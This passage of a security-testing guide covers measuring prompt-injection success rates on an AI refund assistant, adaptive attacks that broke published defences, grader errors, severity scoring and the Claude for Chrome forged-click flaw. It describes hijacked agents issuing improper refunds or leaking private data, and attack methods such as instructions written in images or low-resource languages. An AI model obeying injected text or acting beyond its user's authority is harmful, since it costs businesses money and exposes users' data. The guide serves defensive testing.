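or 1% of attempts. A tester who tries it 20 times will see no refund in 82% of cases. But an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is 99.3%, and will get five refunds on average.

The tester can measure such a chain with fewer runs by testing one step at a time. A step that works 10% of the time takes only 29 runs to detect, compared with 299 for the full chain. Each later step has to start from a state that the previous step actually produced. For instance, if the order agent paraphrases the command, the tester should give the orchestrator the paraphrase, not the original.

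The calculation also helps to compare fixes. If a warning in the prompt halves the success rate of one step, the chain's rate falls to 0.5%, but an attacker who makes 500 attempts still has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting the attacker to ten attempts instead would cut the chance of a refund to about 10%, though opening more accounts would raise it again. If the refund tool's code blocks any payment that lacks a genuine approval, the last step fails however many times the attacker tries.

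### When attempts aren't independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, some attacks nearly always work against a given target, and others never work, no matter how often the attacker repeats them.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI, a centre within NIST, reports tests in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent does a task for its user and meets hostile instructions in the data it reads. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the team tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, and the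 average would have been close to 100%.

The average misleads when an attack's success rate varies between products. Suppose an attack never works on half of a shop's products and works 10% of the time on the other half. Its average rate is 5%, and the formula predicts a 99.4% chance of success within 100 attempts. But 100 attempts on each product will succeed on only about half of them.

Developers' own reports show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. VentureBeat took its figures from Anthropic's February 2026 safety document for Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the safety document for Opus 5. The last column below shows what the results would have been if the attempts were independent and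 each had the first rate as its chance of success.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
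| Opus 5, same newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Repeated attempts made a large difference in every row, but less than the formula predicts. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.6 was still 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, so a rate measured on one product shouldn't be applied to another.

On the newer benchmark, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. The figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site relaying another outlet's report, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, using 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Buyers can't easily check such comparisons against rivals' reports. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI,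 Google and Meta had published by the spring of 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts.

In a product with memory, one attempt can also change the next. A failed attack may leave a note that makes the next one easier, or the shop may block the account. To measure how often an attack succeeds, the tester should reset the copy of the assistant before every run. A separate series without resets is closer to what an attacker would experience.

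### Attackers who change their approach

The formula applies only to the attack tested. If a hostile message fails in all 149 attempts, that message probably works less than 2% of the time, but another wording might work every time. A real attacker will drop what fails and try something else.

In CAISI's tests, the strongest attack already available hijacked the upgraded Sonnet in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office. Their best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back, which shows that they hadn't merely tuned its text to the tasks they used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the simulated travel, banking and Slack environments.

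Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this to 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated attacks propose some hostile texts, score the system's responses, keep the most promising texts and use them to write the next batch. Most of the defences fell to these methods more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences that change the prompt, by marking off parts of the text or repeating the user's request, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.
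- MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, went from 2% to 96%.
- PIGuard, a separate model that looks for injections, held up best of the four detectors tested, and the attack still succeeded 71% of the time.
- MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this method and 95% with it.

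The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively found a working attack every time, while the automated search found one 69% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because a scenario counted as a success if any one of them succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when they attacked detectors, they let the search use each detector's confidence score. Their success rates therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but they don't measure how often an ordinary customer would. They still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. For the refund assistant, the tester should run a fixed set of attacks and then spend a few days trying to beat the defences with full knowledge of how they work. The report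 should give the two results separately, along with the time spent.

### Mistakes in counting successes

Reading the conversations from hundreds of runs is tedious, so testers often have another model decide which attacks worked. Nasr and colleagues warn that these graders are open to attack themselves. A search program rewarded by a grader may also find text that scores well without achieving the attack's goal. The researchers therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

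Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a low success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds in ten of 1,000 runs. The grader recognises nine of the ten but wrongly flags 2% of the 990 failures, which adds about 20. It therefore reports about 29 successes, or 2.9% instead of the true 1%, and about two-thirds of them are false. A grader can also make the rate look too low by missing successes. If it recognises only 70% of them, the tester needs 213 runs instead of 149 to find an attack that works 2% of the time.

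For refunds, checking the ledger avoids the problem. A grader is more useful for questions that no record can answer, such as whether a reply revealed another customer's details in paraphrase. In those cases, a person should read every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures.

The definition of success also affects the rate. In one public competition with more than 272,000 attempts, Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. If an assistant issued an improper refund and told the user about it, the attack would have counted as a failure, though the shop would have lost the same amount of money. The choice of attacks matters too. The Decoder reports that 12.7% of attacks succeeded on average in a 2025 competition, but a selected subset of them broke models' rules 20% to 60% of the time in a single attempt,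 and nearly always within ten attempts.

### Retesting after an update

In CAISI's results, the upgraded Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor did, but new attacks were far more effective against it. A team that reran only the earlier attacks would have missed the new ones. The shop should keep its old attacks and add some new ones whenever it changes models.

Small samples make before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Suppose an attack succeeded in five of 100 runs before an update and one of 100 afterwards. If the update changed nothing and the six successes fell at random among the 200 runs, the new version would have at most one of them about 11% of the time. The shop has some reason to think the update helped, but it needs more runs before relying on that.

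Confirming a fix takes as many runs as finding a weakness of the same size. If an attack used to work 10% of the time, 29 clean runs are reasonable evidence that the rate has fallen. For the three-step chain above, the tester would need 299 clean runs. If the fix is in the refund tool's code, calling the tool directly is a quicker check.

### Scoring the severity

A success rate doesn't measure how much a success would matter. CAISI's average of 57% included both a harmless email and a malicious script that could take over a computer, so CAISI recommends reporting results for each malicious task separately.

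Security teams commonly rate severity with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a weakness a score from 0 to 10. The scorer answers set questions about how an attacker reaches the system, what access they need and what they can damage. OWASP is developing an extension for agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). It takes the CVSS score B and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

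score = [B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T depends on whether a working attack exists, and M depends on how strong the protections are.

Take the finding that a customer can get a $260 refund without a manager's approval because the refund tool pays whenever the refund agent calls it. An attacker can do this over the internet with an ordinary customer account and nobody else's help. It seriously damages the integrity of the shop's payments but exposes no data and interrupts no service. These answers give a CVSS version 4.0 base score of 7.1, which is "high". The ten factors might look like this:

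| Score | Factors |
|---|---|
| 1 each | Acts without a person's agreement; ordinary language drives its actions; behaviour varies between runs |
| 0.5 each | Limited tools; uses some information about its surroundings; only partly traceable decisions; works with a few other agents |
| 0 each | Memory, which this attack doesn't need; changing identity; changing its own code or instructions |

F is then 5. The tester has a working attack, so T is 0.97, and the shop has no effective protection, so M is 1. The result is 7.1 + 2.9 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 8.5, which is also "high".

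The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. If the scorer rates the damage to integrity as low, the CVSS score falls to 5.3, which is "medium", but the AIVSS score falls only to 7.6 and stays "high". OWASP advises using the bands rather than small differences in score, and never averaging scores. The lowest value of M is 0.67, so this finding would score 5.7 even with strong protections. OWASP calls that minimum provisional. It makes little sense for a weakness that a code check has removed. The tester should mark such a weakness as fixed.

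Neither score records how often the attack works. CVSS has a field for attacks that may need several tries, but the field has only two possible values, and OWASP's example of an injected command uses the default value. A useful report therefore gives the success rate beside the score, for example "8.5, high; nine improper refunds in 50 attempts".

### A headline about 100 agents

Some published percentages that look like attack results come from a different kind of study. In June 2026, Tech Times published *AI Agents Fail Security Test* and reported in its headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". The article drew on Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), which covered the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), an assessment of 100 agents.

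Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains that an automated, AI-powered process collected public evidence, such as product documentation and known flaws, and scored those agents' default settings, with people reviewing flagged results. Nobody sent the agents a hostile document, and Adversa AI's overview, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, says the project is "not a penetration test or hands-on security audit". Help Net Security calls the researchers independent, but Adversa AI, which leads the project, sells AI security.

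The 11% are agents that scored at least 5 out of 10 for attack surface, meaning the ways an attacker could reach them, and at least 7 out of 15 for defences. Another 40% had a large attack surface and weak defences. The remaining 49% had smaller attack surfaces, and some of them may also be well defended. Defences that outsiders can't verify score lower, so a low score can reflect missing documentation as well as missing protection.

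A more informative figure from the same study is that 98% of the agents could read private data, took in untrusted content and could send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through a hostile document. Their presence is a good reason to test an agent, but measuring how often attacks succeed requires attacking it.

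## How does this differ from conventional application penetration testing?

A web application tester would recognise most of the checks that protect the shop's money. The work differs where the security control is a language model's interpretation of a text. No test of such a control can cover every wording, and many fixes only make attacks succeed less often.

### What carries over

A conventional tester would check whether a customer can use a function meant for managers, and whether one customer can reach another's orders. They would skip and repeat steps to look for the weakness MITRE lists as CWE-841, and send each service values it shouldn't accept. These tests apply almost unchanged to the refund assistant.

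These testers also assume that an attacker controls the browser, so they don't count a check that runs only in the web page as protection. The same assumption works for a model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. It advises assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information in that input. The refund service should therefore treat a call from the refund agent like a form submitted by a stranger.

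The model's replies need the same suspicion. If the shop's website inserts a reply into a page as HTML, an attacker who gets the model to write a script may be able to run it in the browser of whoever reads the reply. This is cross-site scripting, and the usual defence is to encode the reply so that the browser displays any code in it as text.

Some flaws in AI products don't involve the model. Microsoft's team examined a video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a crafted video file to make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't reach, which is called server-side request forgery. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network, as they would have for any other website that accepts videos.

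Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot in which an eavesdropper reconstructed encrypted replies from their token lengths. Only a change in how the service transmitted replies could fix this leak, however well the model behaved.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026, Manifold Security published a finding about Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that can read and operate web pages using accounts the user is already logged in to. The finding shows how much harm an ordinary bug can do when it gives access to an AI assistant.

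According to The Hacker News (2026), the extension watches claude.ai for a click on a particular button, which contains the number of one of nine fixed tasks. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check. Any other extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could therefore create the button, click it in code and start a task.

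In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task, and Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 on the CVSS severity scale. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran without an approval prompt, and Manifold scored the flaw 9.6.

Manifold demonstrated the trigger by running a short script on claude.ai and confirming in the logs that the extension had accepted a fake click. This proves that an attacker could start the task, but not that the contents of a mailbox would reach the attacker. The Hacker News describes no such theft.

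The missing check is a familiar kind of mistake, and Manifold says one line of code would fix it. The flaw worked the same way whether the user had chosen Opus, Sonnet or Fable. It was serious because the assistant let an extension with access to one website trigger tasks in the user's email.

Manifold classes the attack as indirect prompt injection, which seems a poor fit because the attacker writes none of the text the model follows. Anthropic wrote all nine prompts. "Confused deputy" describes the attack better, since the extension uses the user's authority on behalf of a caller it hasn't identified. A tester would never find this flaw by only planting hostile text in web pages, but might find it quickly by reading the code that handles clicks.

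In spring 2026, the security company LayerX had already reported that any extension, even one without special permissions, could give Claude for Chrome instructions. Anthropic responded by restricting outside callers to the nine tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Manifold objects that this limited which requests callers could make without limiting who could make them.

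Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May, along with a flaw in how the extension set its permissions. The extension's side panel skipped all permission checks if its web address contained a certain setting. Only the extension could build such an address, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit this one.

Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and later closed both. It said the earlier LayerX report already covered the forged click and "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the permissions report as informative, because the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. In July, The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, eight releases after the version Manifold had reported, and found both weaknesses still there. Anthropic hadn't replied publicly by 14 July.

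Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose* notes that version 1.0.81 appeared on 16 July, but it isn't clear whether that version fixed the forged click. In August, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced better safeguards against instructions hidden in web content. Those safeguards address a different attack route, so they don't show whether the forged click was fixed.

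### The two kinds of work side by side

| | Conventional application | AI feature |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Fields, requests and files, mostly in formats that code can check | Any text, image or document that reaches the context |
| Trust boundary | Between components, such as the browser and the server | Also within the context, where no software enforces it |
| Repeatability | The same request usually gives the same result | The same message may work in some attempts and fail in others |
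| Coverage | Testers can list the functions and user roles | Testers can list the decisions, but not the wordings that might change them |
| Proof | A changed record or disclosed data | The same, with the number of attempts and the model and prompt versions |
| Repair | A code change can remove the flaw | A code change can block the harm; a new prompt or model usually lowers a rate |
| Change without a code release | New settings or data | Also a supplier's new model, an added document, a saved memory or a round of training |

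The input row includes images. Microsoft's team tested a model that reads images and found that the model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the same kind of request was written on an image. If the shop lets customers send photographs of a fault, the tester should put instructions in a photograph as well as in the chat.

Flaws in AI features tend to be less repeatable than conventional ones, but the difference is easy to overstate. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that conventional flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. They contrast these with harmful content, such as a biased picture, where a tester may not know how often a prompt will produce it or why, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. An improper refund avoids that disagreement because the ledger shows the payment, but the tester still has to measure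 how often it happens and may never learn why one wording worked. Some conventional flaws are also hard to reproduce, such as one that appears only when two refund requests arrive within milliseconds of each other.

A change of model can alter which attacks are worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can often read text encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while smaller ones may not. Testing a small model with encoded instructions would probably waste time, but the test becomes worthwhile if the shop moves to a larger model. They also found that larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family generally followed instructions better, which may make them easier to misuse. A clean report on the old model is therefore weak evidence that the new one is secure, even if the shop's code hasn't changed.

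A new version number isn't evidence that a flaw was fixed. Claude for Chrome went through eight releases with the same faulty click handler.

### One weakness and two testers

Suppose a customer wants a refund on a $180 coffee grinder. The price is below the $200 limit, so no manager will see the request. The shop's policy doesn't allow refunds for items bought more than 30 days ago or damaged by the customer. The refund service pays if the refund agent has recorded a "yes", and it checks nothing else about eligibility.

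The conventional tester sends requests straight to the refund service. They try another customer's order, a higher amount, the same refund twice and a request with no eligibility record, and the service refuses them all. They then create a "yes" eligibility decision for a grinder bought two years ago, and the service pays the refund. The tester reports that the service accepts an eligibility decision without checking the purchase date. One request is enough to reproduce the flaw.

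For this tester, the fix is a rule in the service that reads the date from the order system. They repeat the request and expect a refusal. They also try an order on its 30th day and one on its 31st, and check that a valid refund still goes through. If these tests pass, they close the finding.

A less careful conventional tester might have missed it because the "yes" comes from one of the shop's own components. Someone who trusts internal components would see a process working as designed.

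The AI feature tester starts in the chat, posing as a customer with a two-week-old grinder. They admit to dropping it but argue for a refund anyway. In nine of 50 new conversations, the refund agent records a "yes" and the refund is paid. The report gives that rate, the wordings used, the model and prompt versions, and the nine ledger entries.

The date rule doesn't help here, because the grinder is new and no database records that the customer dropped it. If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions and the tester then gets no refunds in 50 new attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 accounts could expect six refunds, or $1,080.

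The tester could accept this as a smaller risk if the owner agrees to bear it, but shouldn't report the flaw as removed. If the owner wants it removed, staff could inspect each returned grinder before the refund service pays, so the model's "yes" would only start the return.

### Can prompt injection be fixed as SQL injection was?

Some security professionals regard AI testing as application testing with a few additions. The findings above support this view, since the forged click, the outdated video program and the booking service that never looked up a payment all had conventional causes and fixes. Schellman takes a moderate version of this view, reminding readers that ordinary web weaknesses still matter.

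The stronger claim, that most serious findings are familiar application flaws, needs a count of findings by cause, which neither Schellman nor Microsoft's team gives. Bullwinkel and colleagues also argue for looking at both kinds of weakness. In one of their operations, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. A second injection made the system write a script that ran those functions and sent out private user data. Application testing alone would have missed the prompt injections, and the testers might not have learned that the model's output could run as code if they had tested only the model.

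David C argues the opposite by comparison with SQL injection, an attack on databases that security professionals have known about for almost 30 years. Suppose the shop's order search builds a database command that includes whatever the customer types. If the text contains the right punctuation, the database treats it as part of the command instead of a name to look for, and the search might return everybody's orders.

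A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and separately sends the user's text to fill the blank. The database never runs that text as a command.

A prompt has no such blank. Developers can label a customer's message as data, but the model processes the label as more text. David C thinks treating the two attacks as alike is dangerous because it leads people to expect an equivalent fix. He advises owners to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection and, if the remaining risk is too high, to consider whether a language model suits the task.

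Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than it can hold and the excess may run as code. Buffer overflows still exist, but layers of defence now largely contain them. David C's article, published 11 months later, groups buffer overflows with SQL injection because the remedies for both keep data and commands apart. If he is right, the comparison with buffer overflows is too optimistic for the model itself. It may still hold for a whole product, whose developers can build the separation outside the model.

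David C recommends doing that. He cites, among early work on such designs, the paper that introduced CaMeL, in which a program fixes the steps before any model reads untrusted text. He also likes a simpler rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. In the shop, an assistant that had read a customer's ticket could then do only what that customer could do, even if a manager had asked for the summary. This would stop a planted instruction from using the manager's rights, but it would also stop the assistant from doing some of the manager's legitimate work after reading the ticket.

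Newer work mostly shifts attention from the model's mistakes to what it has the power to do. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, distinguishes implementation bugs, which a supplier can fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch changes. He says that teams that assessed browser agents like ordinary extensions saw two clean rounds of patches in 2026 but no reduction in exposure. Constantin argues that the forged click and three other attacks published in July share one flaw. All four show the danger of giving an agent access to private accounts, but they need different fixes, because a single check would reject a forged click while no comparable check recognises every false statement in an email.

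Models have also become harder to mislead. Anthropic reported that 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, a rate that would have looked remarkable two years earlier. This weakens the case that prompt injection makes every agent unsafe, but David C's argument doesn't depend on a high rate. Even at 2.0%, a persistent attacker can gain from trying again, which isn't true against a parameterised query.

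The dispute therefore matters less for decisions that code can make from reliable records, such as whether an order is 30 days old, because conventional methods and repairs find and remove the flaw. David C has the better argument for decisions that need a model to interpret a stranger's text.

Even flaws that can be fixed may cause breaches for years after they are discovered. According to David C, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults. He fears that companies will repeat this pattern as they add language models to most of their applications.

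### When a finding counts as repaired

A testing company that publishes a repair rate for AI findings has to define a repair, and it has a commercial interest in the definition because it sells the tests. For example, Anthropic closed both of Manifold's reports on Claude for Chrome, so the repair rate would be 100% if closing a report counted as a repair. But the code behind both findings was the same in version 1.0.80 as when Manifold reported it, so the rate would be zero if a repair required a code change.

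Severity figures have a similar problem, because the forged click counts as "high" or "critical" depending on one user setting. Customers who pay for a test of an AI feature may also not resemble companies in general. Anyone comparing AI findings with conventional ones therefore needs to know how many products the company tested, who chose them, who rated the findings and whether anybody repeated the attack after the repair.

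It is also hard to say whether a lower attack rate counts as a fix. When Anthropic previewed its browser extension in August 2025, it reported that new safeguards had cut the rate of successful attacks from 23.6% to 11.2% in a set of 123 test cases. By conventional standards, an attack that still works about one time in nine is an open finding. Both figures date from the preview and are now old. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks, but two days earlier he had written that he expected such an extension to be impossible to build safely.

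Because some risk remains, monitoring has to be part of the repair. David C points out that attackers will probably need to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. In the shop, ten rejected refund calls from one account in an hour should trigger an alert. Attacks that look like normal use are harder to detect. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports Manifold's warning that browser activity and network connections can look unchanged while an assistant carries out unauthorised actions.

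### Suppliers, bug bounties and skills

The useful scope of a test depends on who runs the model and who trained it. If the shop rents a model from a supplier, the tester can examine the prompts, tools, permissions and handling of replies, but can't inspect the model or change how the supplier trains it. If the owner runs an open model itself, Schellman also recommends checking that its protection against unauthorised access is configured correctly. For a model the owner has trained or fine-tuned, Schellman adds checks on the training data and the risk that the model leaks it, as well as attacks aimed at that particular model.

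The shop can report a weakness in a rented model, but the supplier decides whether and when to fix it. Meanwhile, the shop can only work around it, perhaps by removing a tool or lowering the refund limit. Users of Claude for Chrome were in a similar position. The Hacker News advised them to turn off "Act without asking" and review any extension that could change data on claude.ai. Following this advice restored the approval step, but a forged click was still possible.

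Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, set their own rules about what counts. Manifold submitted two reports to Anthropic's programme, and Anthropic closed one as already known and the other as informative. OpenClaw's policy excludes reports that show only prompt injection. A rejected report can therefore describe a real risk, and a low number of accepted reports doesn't show that a product is safe.

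A supplier is more likely to accept an outsider's report if it shows a boundary failing, such as a payment in the ledger with no approval on record. The supplier may also respond by withdrawing the feature. Weizman says in *ThisBash Escape* that Anthropic accepted a report that a browser extension could direct an agent on the user's computer, and chose to retire the feature.

A team that tests AI features needs its conventional skills and several new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues use PyRIT, their automated toolkit, to try many variations of an attack and estimate how often it works. But they found attacks written by hand often did as well as mathematically optimised ones. They use models to grade simple results and rely on specialists in fields such as medicine. For the refund assistant, the specialist is someone who knows the returns policy well enough to identify wrong refunds.

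The shop should also test in every language its customers write in. In Microsoft's tests of Phi-3.5, safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but the team says it doesn't yet know how far this extends to languages with less training data.

Experience with web applications can mislead a tester. David C says he has met many security professionals with that background who assume prompt injection works like SQL injection. A tester who assumes this may look for something like a parameterised query, see that the developers have marked off the customer's text in the prompt, and wrongly accept that as equivalent protection.
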